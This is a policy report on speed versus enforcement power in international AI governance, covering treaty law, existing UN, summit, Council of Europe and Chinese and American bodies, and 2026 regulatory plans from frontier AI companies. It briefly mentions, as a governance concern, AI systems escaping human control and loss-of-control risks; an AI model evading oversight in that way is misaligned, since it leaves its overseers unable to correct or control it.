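# Speed and Enforcement Power in International AI Governance

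## What does it mean for an international body to have power, and why does speed matter?

International AI governance is the joint effort of governments to discuss and study artificial intelligence (AI), agree rules for it and, in the more ambitious proposals, check that developers follow those rules. Much of it concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a small number of developers build. Governments work through international bodies, meaning any standing forum, network or organisation in which several governments act together, with or without a treaty. Most of the bodies that deal with AI were set up quickly and can do little more than hold meetings and publish advice. A body that could inspect developers or penalise violations would need an agreement that is slower and harder to reach. This suggests a trade-off between speed and power, although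 not all agreements on other subjects fit the pattern.

Frontier AI raises questions that no single state can settle. A model trained in one country can reach users and harm people in many others, but the home government is best placed to compel its developer. According to Chatham House, a London policy institute, the companies that build frontier systems are overwhelmingly American or Chinese, and many other governments depend on those two countries for access to the technology. A leading state that restrains its own developers also risks losing ground to its rival, as critics of any slowdown regularly argue. The literature review *International AI Institutions* describes two ways a state can still exert some influence abroad, through export controls on the chips that AI needs and through domestic rules that spill over into other jurisdictions, as in the "Brussels effect" of European Union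 law. Chatham House, however, judges that the Brussels effect has yet to materialise in AI. Even a far-reaching domestic law gives a government no right to send inspectors into laboratories on another state's territory without that state's agreement.

### How an agreement comes to bind

Such an agreement is usually a treaty, a written agreement between states that is binding in international law. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) contains the basic rules on how a treaty becomes binding. Governments first negotiate a text and adopt it, which fixes its content. Adoption requires the consent of all the states that drew up the text or, at an international conference, the votes of two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Representatives then sign. If a signature is subject to ratification, the state is not yet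 bound by the treaty's terms, but it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, at least until it makes clear that it will not join.

Ratification is the step in which a state that has signed a treaty agrees to be bound by it. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*, this step gives governments time to seek approval at home and pass the laws the treaty requires. The last step is entry into force, when the treaty starts to bind the states that have ratified it. Treaties with many parties commonly require a minimum number of ratifications first, and some also set conditions on which states must be among them. The Paris Agreement on climate change, for instance, needed at least 55 parties that together accounted for an estimated 55 per cent of global emissions. Such a condition prevents a treaty from starting without enough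 of the states that matter, but it also allows those states to delay it.

Treaties can take years to enter into force. The Vienna Convention dates from May 1969 but entered into force only in January 1980. The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, which the UN General Assembly adopted in September 1996 after negotiators failed to reach consensus, was still not in force 17 years later, as the Sri Lankan diplomat Palitha Kohona pointed out in Global Issues' *Arms Trade Treaty May Take Years to Be Legally Binding* (2013). Treaty law lets states move faster by agreeing to apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force, letting signature alone express their consent, or exchanging diplomatic notes. The United Nations Treaty Collection describes the exchange of notes as popular for its speed and, sometimes, as a way around legislative approval.

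Soft law covers declarations, standards, codes and pledges that create expectations but no legal duty. Governments still have to negotiate the wording, but once they adopt it, they don't have to ratify it or wait for enough other states to do so. They often call a text a "declaration" to signal that it isn't legally binding, as they did with the Rio Declaration on environment and development in 1992. The states behind the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an accord on security and cooperation in Europe, went further and specified that it could not be registered with the United Nations as a treaty.

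### Obligation, precision and delegation

Treaties differ so much in strength that the line between treaties and soft law is less informative than it looks. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) proposed three dimensions for comparing them. Obligation is the degree to which a rule or commitment legally binds states. Precision is the degree to which the rules unambiguously define the conduct they require, authorise or forbid. Delegation is the degree to which states have given third parties, such as courts or international organisations, the job of carrying out the rules, interpreting them in particular cases and settling disputes over them, and sometimes of writing new ones.

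Each dimension is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property is high on all three. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water is binding and quite precise but delegates almost no authority. The Helsinki Final Act was moderately precise but imposed no legal obligation and delegated little authority. Abbott and colleagues describe the World Bank as having weak obligations and loose rules but a fair amount of delegated administrative authority. An organisation may therefore be capable even if it operates with few binding rules, and some binding treaties create no body that can act on them.

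Vague wording leaves states room to excuse themselves when they interpret their own duties, but it may give an international body more power when states delegate interpretation to it. In the 1998 negotiations over the charter of an international criminal court, the United States pressed for exact definitions of each offence because it wanted to avoid a broad delegation of authority. According to Abbott and colleagues, combining loose rules with strong delegation is a common and effective response to uncertainty, since the body can fill in the details as cases arise. This may be relevant to AI, whose future risks are hard to list in advance.

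The three dimensions do not measure whether states comply or how demanding the rules are, both of which Abbott and colleagues deliberately left out. A treaty could score high on all three and still require governments to do only what they were already doing. An agreement's depth, which is how much it changes states' behavior from what it would have been without the agreement, has to be judged separately.

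### Five levels of power

Delegation comes closest to what people usually mean by an international body's power. Abbott and colleagues place it on a scale from a forum for negotiations to binding regulations and centralised enforcement. Five levels are enough to compare most existing and proposed bodies.

| Level | What the body may do | Familiar example |
|---|---|---|
| Convene | Bring governments together to talk | The Group of Seven (G7), a club of large industrial democracies |
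| Assess | Gather evidence and report on it | The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate science |
| Set standards | Write rules for states or companies to follow | The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which issues technical rules on food |
| Inspect | Check on the spot whether a party keeps its commitments | The weapons inspections that the UN Security Council imposed on Iraq |
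| Penalise | Impose a cost for a breach, or authorise others to do so | The World Trade Organization, under which an injured member may withdraw trade concessions |

A body need not pass through these levels in order, and it can reach a high level without being large. The World Trade Organization does not fine its members; the member harmed by a breach raises trade barriers in response, and the organisation's rules make this legitimate. The inspections in Iraq were also unusual because the Security Council imposed them on one state for violating international law, whereas most inspectorates need the prior agreement of the states they inspect.

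The boundary between assessing and inspecting needs particular care with AI. Climate scientists can take many of their measurements without asking an oil company for permission. Research on digital technologies often runs into restrictions on data access. *International AI Institutions* attributes this objection to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, who nonetheless favour a scientific panel for the field. A panel with no right of access can report only what developers publish or choose to share. Verification, which means using inspection, measurement or other evidence to check whether a party keeps its commitments, requires more than this voluntary disclosure.

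A rule can also be binding without being enforceable. It is binding if the law requires parties to follow it, and enforceable if others can detect a breach and impose consequences for it. Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons legally commits the parties to pursue negotiations "in good faith" on nuclear disarmament. But it sets no date and no measure of progress, and no inspector could establish on a given day that a government had stopped trying. Most arms control treaties are weakened further by a clause that lets a party withdraw if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

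The World Bank's policies on environmental impact show the reverse. They do not legally bind a government that has not borrowed under them, but a government that rejects them may not get the loan. Once the parties write the policies into a loan agreement, they become binding, and a panel at the Bank supervises compliance, often after private complaints. The Bank has leverage before any legal duty exists because it controls something governments want. Abbott and colleagues observe that international lenders have the most leverage of this kind, though other organisations can refuse technical assistance or the right to take part.

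### What counts as speed

Speed is best measured as three intervals: from a proposal to an agreed text, from that text to its entry into force, and from entry into force to a body with the staff and budget to do its work. Soft law eliminates the second interval but shortens the other two much less.

The start of the first interval is often debatable. Almost two decades of multilateral scientific assessments came before governments formally set up the climate panel. Roberts, whose criticism appears in *International AI Institutions*, takes this history as a warning against expecting to copy the panel quickly for AI. Counting only from the formal proposal would make the panel look faster than it was.

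The third interval is easy to overlook because no formal event marks its end. Regulators need money, computing power and people who understand the models, and even rich governments struggle to supply them. Chatham House reports that the European Union allocated €1 billion to enforce and implement its AI Act, and that Britain committed £100 million over two years when it announced its AI Safety Institute in 2023. The British sum is less than the major private laboratories spend in a week. Both the EU and Britain have tax revenue behind them, while the United Nations is facing spending cuts as it tries to build technical capacity.

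A delay matters more when the subject of the agreement changes quickly. One measure of how quickly AI changes is the time horizon used by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that the model is expected to complete with a given reliability, usually 50 per cent. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time horizon, on tasks drawn largely from software, doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows by a factor of 2 to the power *t*/3.6 in *t* months.

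The Paris Agreement entered into force on 4 November 2016, just under 11 months after its adoption in December 2015, according to the UNFCCC. In 11 months, the length of the tasks that the best AI models can manage would double about three times, an eightfold increase. If the best models could manage one-hour tasks when negotiators adopted a text, they would manage eight-hour tasks when it took effect. Over three years, task length would double ten times, growing about a thousandfold, from one hour to roughly half a year of full-time work.

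This calculation extends a measured trend and is not a forecast. The trend looks fairly solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation, though the horizons of individual models were much less certain. A 10 per cent change in the doubling time, in either direction, would put the three-year multiple between about 550 and 2,200.

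A multiple of task length is harder to interpret. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold steps. Completing tasks a thousand times longer therefore does not show that a model is a thousand times more capable. Most of the tasks also have results that a computer can check. Models did worse on work that calls for judgment. For example, METR's staff found that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's and Google's data on their internal work to argue that real horizons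 are far shorter than extrapolations of the METR trend imply and are growing more slowly.

These objections affect the size of the multiple more than the problem it poses for negotiators. At half METR's measured pace, three years would still bring five doublings, a 32-fold increase in task length. The delay can also recur after a treaty is in force. Unless a treaty sets its own amendment procedure, an amendment needs the consent of all the parties and the same formalities as the original. A treaty that listed dangerous capabilities one by one could therefore fall out of date and take years to correct. Governments can avoid this by letting a body update the list itself, but they must agree at the outset to give it more authority.

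## Which international AI bodies exist, how fast were they set up and what can they do?

As of December 2026, almost all the international bodies that governments have created for AI can only convene governments or assess AI. A few set voluntary standards. The European Union regulates developers in its own market under its AI Act, but no wider body has a right to inspect or penalise a frontier developer. The bodies differ far more in how long they took to set up and in their membership than in their powers.

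Governments began with statements of principle. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 38 members are mostly rich countries, adopted a Recommendation on AI in 2019. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey et al., 2026) describes it as the first intergovernmental document on AI. The G20, a group of the world's largest economies, modelled its AI principles on the Recommendation. In November 2021 UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI, which 193 countries have signed. None of these texts is legally binding on governments or companies.

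Most other early initiatives had far fewer members. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, compared seven non-UN initiatives, including the OECD and G20 principles and the declarations from the first two AI summits. Only the G7 countries had joined all seven, and 118 countries, most of them poorer, had joined none.

### The United Nations panel and dialogue

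The Advisory Body was slow to start, although it could only give advice. The UN Secretary-General proposed such a body in his 2020 Roadmap for Digital Cooperation but did not convene it until October 2023. Its 39 members, who came from 33 countries and served in a personal capacity, had 12 months to make recommendations.

The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI was asked to consider the functions, form and timeline of a possible international AI agency. In its final report, in September 2024, it chose not to recommend one yet. After consultations, it concluded that nobody had yet made the case for an agency that could check compliance and enforce rules, and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation. It also considered only what the UN could realistically achieve within a year, which favoured a light design regardless of the merits of a stronger one.

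The members left open the possibility of creating an agency later. They named developments that might justify one, such as the prospect of AI systems that nobody can control, systems that nobody can trace to a person, company or state, and signs of "superintelligence". The agency they sketched could investigate incidents and verify compliance with international obligations. They also warned that AI is so fast and opaque that governments might respond too late if they waited for a threat to emerge. In the meantime, they wanted a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue to watch for threats. This works only if the panel can see a danger coming, but the first signs that a model was escaping control might well appear inside its developer's laboratory.

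The United Nations (2024) released the report on 19 September. Three days later, the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation in which governments promised to create the panel and the dialogue. They took another 11 months to settle the two bodies' terms. Diplomats had a first draft of the resolution by 19 March 2025, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), and the Assembly adopted the final text, resolution A/RES/79/325, without a vote on 26 August.

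A resolution of this kind needs no ratification, but the General Assembly still had to appoint the panel's members, which it did in February 2026. Minkara, of the UN Information Center in Washington, says their term began on 12 February. They first met on 3 March, according to Oweke in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The United Nations (2026) released the panel's preliminary report on 1 July, 21 months after the Compact, and expects the first comprehensive report in 2027.

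The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) gives the panel a narrow mandate. Its 40 experts assess AI by "synthesizing and analysing existing research". They produce "one annual policy-relevant but non-prescriptive summary report", plus thematic briefs where they see a need. Both the panel and the dialogue are "limited to the non-military domain". The experts may consult outsiders informally, but the resolution gives them no right to obtain data from developers or to test models. The Secretary-General must staff the panel within existing resources, and anything more depends on voluntary contributions.

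The Advisory Body had asked for more than this. It wanted quarterly research digests, ad hoc reports on new risks and a twice-yearly dialogue at which states could voluntarily share information about serious AI incidents. The General Assembly settled on one meeting a year of up to two days, and its resolution does not mention incidents.

The panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, kept to the mandate. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the panel's evidence. The preliminary report is still useful to governments. For example, it estimates that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. But an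 annual assessment can quickly become outdated. The panel put the doubling time for the software tasks that AI agents can handle at roughly four to seven months, and by November METR's estimate was already below that range, at about 3.6 months.

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Tanner and colleagues describe it as the first international AI forum to seat all 193 UN member states alongside companies, researchers and civil society. More than 1,500 written submissions preceded it. Governments' top priority was help with building their own AI capacity, while most other groups put safety first. The United States took part only at working level, through a White House adviser who stressed adoption and economic growth.

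The meeting produced a proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would connect existing initiatives without creating a regulator above states. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) argues that this has some value for countries outside the rivalry between the United States and China. Those countries could agree on shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports, but the paper argues that the proposal cannot place binding constraints on either power. The dialogue's second session will take place in New York in May 2027, after which the General Assembly may decide whether the panel and the dialogue continue.

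Parts of the UN can move faster when they don't need a resolution. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecommunications agency, launched an AI for Good Global Commission on 2 July 2026 and held its first meeting six days later. Its roughly 44 members include heads of state and technology executives. Their priority is to reach the 2.2 billion people still offline, a task that does not require any government or company to accept a restriction.

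### Summits, safety institutes and the G7

The AI summits started faster than the UN bodies. Britain announced the first one in June 2023 and held it at Bletchley Park that November, where the United States and China both signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Summits followed in Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the series has grown in scale and has named hosts up to 2028. But it still has only an ad hoc secretariat, and each host largely sets the agenda, which the paper argues limits the series' long-term influence on policy. The paper recommends a more durable secretariat and separate technical meetings so that work on frontier AI does not get lost in larger public events. Three years after Bletchley, the series has therefore not completed the last of the three intervals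 that make up speed, which ends with a staffed and funded body.

A more technical network grew out of the Seoul summit of May 2024. Nine countries and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco that November. A safety institute is a public body that tests advanced models and studies how to test them better. The members compare methods and run joint tests. In December 2025 they renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

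Several of these institutes examine models before release, which resembles inspection, but they get access through domestic arrangements. The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Tanner and colleagues. A presidential order of June 2026 set up a further framework under which developers can give the US government up to 30 days' access before release. The framework is voluntary, and the order expressly disclaims mandatory licensing. A developer that refused access would break no international rule, and the network could not compel it to comply.

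The G7 began the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023, and it led to a voluntary code of conduct for developers that October. In February 2025, the OECD opened a framework for companies to report how they apply the code. The code puts the process at the standard-setting level, one above the UN panel. However, reporting is voluntary, and the evidence of compliance comes from the companies themselves. Officials updated the framework in May 2026, but G7 leaders did not mention the process in the texts they adopted at Évian the next month.

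### A binding treaty without inspectors

The Council of Europe took longer to produce its treaty on AI. This 46-member organisation in Strasbourg promotes human rights and democracy and is separate from the European Union. A drafting group worked on the text from 2022, and the organisation adopted the Framework Convention on AI on 17 May 2024. CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) describes it as the first legally binding international treaty on AI, open to countries outside Europe and covering the whole life of an AI system from design to decommissioning.

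The convention requires its parties to ensure that AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess and reduce risks, keep enough information for people to contest decisions that affect them, and provide remedies when a system violates someone's rights. The parties can mostly decide how to do this. On the three dimensions of legalization, the convention is high on obligation, fairly low on precision and very low on delegation.

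The Council of Europe's AI convention binds private developers less tightly than governments. It applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, Article 3 lets each party either apply the convention's principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures" that fit the convention's purpose. According to the declarations listed in the Dutch government's treaty database under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, Norway will apply the principles and obligations to private companies, while Ukraine has chosen other measures. The European Union will meet its duty by implementing its AI Act, so the convention seems to add little to what EU law already required.

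Three exemptions narrow the convention further. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover matters of national defence. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Much of the concern about frontier AI is about areas where these exemptions apply, namely military uses and models that developers are still testing internally.

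Once the convention is in force, the parties will meet in a Conference of the Parties. Each must report to it within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference can recommend how to interpret and apply the text and can help settle disputes, but it has no inspectors and cannot impose penalties. The convention is therefore binding but not enforceable at the international level. It also requires parties to set up independent oversight at home, and a government could enforce the rules itself by giving its regulator strong powers.

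The Council of Europe's AI convention does not bind anyone yet. On 23 October 2026 the Dutch government's treaty database listed 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and the European Union, but not China. Only the EU had ratified, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced on 15 May. According to Eunews, the convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, and takes effect on the first day of the month following a three-month wait. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so all three member ratifications are still missing. If the last of the required ratifications came in December 2026, the convention would take effect on 1 April 2027.

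The Paris Agreement required 55 parties and entered into force in under 11 months. The AI convention needs a tenth as many ratifications but has not entered into force after more than two and a half years, so a high threshold cannot explain the delay. Fear of inspectors cannot explain it either, because the convention has none. The convention therefore does not fit a simple trade-off between speed and power, since governments accepted the delays of a treaty but got hardly more international enforcement than a resolution would have given them.

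### Washington and Beijing

China has founded its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. Its reported founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Serbia, but no major Western democracy.

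WAICO's stated role is to help developing countries acquire skills and infrastructure. At its launch, President Xi Jinping offered 5,000 training places over five years and cooperation centres with the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. Neither Graylin and colleagues nor Tanner and colleagues report that WAICO has any power to inspect developers or penalise members. Speakers at a policy meeting summarised by Tanner and colleagues thought WAICO was more about appearances than clear commitments.

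WAICO nonetheless went from proposal to signature in 12 months, which is notably fast for a new intergovernmental organisation, probably because it offers most of its members something they want and asks little in return. It is less clear whether WAICO will compete with the UN. It could set technical standards and make members dependent on Chinese technology before the UN agrees on anything binding, or it could supply the training and computing power that the UN also wants to provide. Graylin and colleagues suspect that WAICO is intended to compete, but find that its actual programme largely complements the UN's. They recommend that Western governments engage with WAICO, perhaps as observers, instead of boycotting it.

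The United States leads a rival grouping, Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. It had 24 signatories after its second summit in June 2026. Its founding declaration is non-binding, but the United States controls goods that the other signatories need. Participants in the meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought many signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American frontier models. That dependence could give the United States the kind of leverage the World Bank has over borrowers. So far, though, Pax Silica has used its position to coordinate supply chains and promote growth. The first project it plans to fund is a pilot with Panama's ports and customs.

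The United States and China, the two governments that matter most for frontier AI, have also begun to deal with each other directly. After a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November (Associated Press, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, ABC News, 2026). The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after President Donald Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. Without rules on these points, either government could keep quiet about an incident without breaking the agreement.

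Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November and, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters in AsiaOne, 2026). The scope is unclear because Bessent referred first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions", which would cover far less. He did not describe any way for one side to check on the other. But the agreement does address military uses of AI, which the UN resolution and the Council of Europe convention both leave out. The United States had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips earlier the same week, so limited cooperation on safety can evidently continue alongside open rivalry.

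### How the bodies compare

Companies can agree on a text even faster. In early December 2026, several developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten commitments to develop AI responsibly and keep it under human control. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that negotiations had begun only two months earlier, after King Charles III invited the participants to a meeting in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit that holds conferences on relations between Britain and the United States, drafted the text. It is unclear whether the principles bind their signatories in any way.

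The commitments that the White House obtained from leading developers in September 2026 are more specific. LaCasse reports that the companies have until 31 December to launch internal safety teams and arrange outside evaluation, and until 31 January 2027 to set up internal controls and independent compliance committees. Enforcement requires detecting failures, and the dates make that easier, but nobody outside the process knows what will happen to a company that misses a deadline.

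Governments have not always set up bodies with weak mandates quickly. The summit series took five months to go from announcement to first meeting, while the UN panel, which also has no power over developers, took more than 17 months from the Compact. Much of the difference probably comes from the number of governments that had to agree. Britain could issue invitations on its own authority, but the whole General Assembly had to accept the panel's terms.

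These cases cannot show how long it would take to set up a strong global AI body, because no government has yet helped create one. In the table below, the proposal date is the date of the first public commitment or announcement, or the start of drafting where that is clearer. The table includes the Dumfries House Principles for comparison, although they have not created a body.

| Body or text | Proposed | Began work | Members | Highest level of power |
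|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dumfries House Principles | October 2026 | Signed December 2026 | AI companies | Set standards (voluntary) |
| AI summit series | June 2023 | November 2023 | Varies by summit | Convene |
| Network of AI safety institutes | May 2024 | November 2024 | 10 founding members | Assess |
| Hiroshima reporting framework | May 2023 | February 2025 | G7 governments; companies report if they choose | Set standards (voluntary) |
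| UN Scientific Panel | September 2024 | March 2026 | 40 experts | Assess |
| UN Global Dialogue | September 2024 | July 2026 | 193 states | Convene |
| WAICO | July 2025 | Founding agreement signed July 2026 | 29 founding states | Convene |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | September 2026 | Dialogue scheduled for November 2026 | 2 states | Convene |
| Council of Europe Framework Convention | 2022 | Not yet in force | 21 signatories, 1 ratification | Assess, once in force |

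## What do the stronger proposals of 2025 and 2026 ask for?

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 call for the power to inspect frontier developers, and a few call for the power to stop a release or a training run. No international body has either power today. The most detailed penalties appear in plans for a regulator inside the United States and in treaty drafts that no government has adopted. Governments' own proposals are much vaguer about what would happen to a violator.

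### Three plans from company leaders

In June and July 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each published a plan for regulating frontier AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called in the Financial Times on 1 July for the United States to lead an international forum of government representatives and independent experts. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), the forum would set standards, analyse the capabilities and risks of models, and make the technology available "to nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". Altman based the proposal partly on the International Atomic Energy Agency and international financial standards.

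Altman had raised the idea two weeks earlier, at a lunch with G7 leaders in Évian. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) quotes Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, who hoped common standards would be a "pathway" to "ongoing and continued access to the frontier models". The other governments had reason to listen, because the United States had cut off foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models the week before. But the US government did that alone, through a Commerce Department order. A forum could threaten to withhold American models only if the US government agreed.

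Access to models gives the forum most leverage over countries that can't get comparable ones elsewhere. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, almost equalled the top models from OpenAI and Anthropic that July. The forum's power over developers is less clear. Altman wrote that it could serve as "a governance mechanism over the labs", and Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* says the plan would use access to markets as well as models, which would matter to any developer that sells abroad. But outsiders can see little of what happens inside a data centre, and SiliconANGLE calls enforcement "the open question". Neither Axios nor SiliconANGLE reports a start date. OpenAI's plan for domestic regulation, published a month earlier, is also cautious, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*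 (2026) points out that the plan's evaluator could not block a release.

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a more detailed plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July. He proposes a standards body for AI modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers. The industry pays for FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. The new body would use benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models, and would test those models for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology. Developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a requirement to pass them before deploying a model in the United States "could quickly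 follow". The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

The first stage of this plan would add little to existing legal powers. The presidential order of June 2026, which HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes, already provides for a voluntary government review of the same maximum length. Hassabis would add a permanent staff with its own tests, and reviews could later become compulsory. A developer that then failed or refused a review would lose the American market, a heavy penalty for any company that sells there.

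In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, Hassabis gave a timetable of "months" and hoped the body would be working "before year-end", though this applies only to the voluntary stage. According to Kahn, Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, understood the pragmatic case for starting with voluntary rules but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to mandatory ones.

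The condition for moving to the second stage may also be hard to meet. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy argue in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that the science of testing frontier models is not settled. Models become too capable for existing benchmarks to measure, and a certificate loses its value when the developer changes the model. A company that wanted to delay compulsory testing could therefore argue, with some justification, that the tests were not yet robust.

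*Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is the earliest of the three plans and asks for the most power. It follows the example of the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aircraft safety in the United States. A qualified third party would have to test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then "block or deter" the deployment of a model that presented unacceptable risks.

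The framework that Anthropic (2026) released alongside the essay covers developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would have to bring in an independent evaluator with access to its most capable models and unredacted risk reports. Developers would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days. A developer that skipped the tests would face fines that rise with its global revenue and with repeated violations. Under one option for stronger enforcement, an agency could also seek a ban on further releases until the developer corrected the violation and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

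In the framework, Anthropic writes that there should "ultimately" be a way to block or deter unsafe models, and that policymakers "could begin with a lighter-touch model". This is less definite than Axios's description of the agency as able to block a release "from Day 1". One of the framework's safeguards would require the agency to go to court for every remedy. Another would let it act only on specific violations, not on its own assessment of the risk.

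Amodei's plan also depends on Congress, and Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic addressed the plan to Congress. Amodei writes that Congress can take several years to act, and the six-month deadline for evaluators starts only after it does. Altman expected a "basic framework" from Congress after he first testified there in 2023, but he told Axios that it still had not come (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026).

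Hassabis and Amodei both propose American regulators, not international bodies, although both hope that other countries will follow. Hassabis's second stage would apply to foreign developers that want American customers. If the tests were strict enough, other governments might come to rely on them, as many drug regulators rely on their American counterpart. But Kahn points out that a rule on market access could not stop a government from building a dangerous model for its own army. The design could also put off allies. Nguyen and colleagues expect the EU, the UK, South Korea and Japan to be reluctant to let a body funded by American companies judge international standards, and recommend reserving seats for allied governments from the start.

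Internationally, Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that would coordinate safety rules, share chips and chipmaking equipment among its members, and deny both to adversaries. Other countries could join later if they met its standards. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, so the coalition would have no inspectors with the right to work across borders. A state that stayed outside would have less access to chips and trade, but that might lead China to build up its own supply.

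### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are already working on a version of Hassabis's idea, though without the government. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that they were in talks even before Amodei publicly urged AI developers to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the group aims to launch at the end of the year or in early 2027.

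Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a body provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that its standards would cover pre-release tests, incident reports and the certification of independent auditors. In late September, the companies were still considering candidates for chief executive and had not set out what the Authority could do to a developer that broke its rules.

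The companies had wanted federal oversight. In July, the White House was reviewing a proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, to put a body of this kind under the SEC. According to Stan, the plan stalled when a draft presidential order failed to win enough support within the administration. The companies could keep roughly to Hassabis's timetable by going ahead alone, but they lost the legal basis for his second stage. A private association can publish a bad test result or expel a member, but it cannot keep a model off the American market or compel a developer that never joined.

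### Would these bodies favour the largest companies?

The main objection to the companies' plans is that they could lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. The cost of certification could be one cause. Axios points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated process. Start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder, so rules meant to make AI safer could also protect the market leaders from competition.

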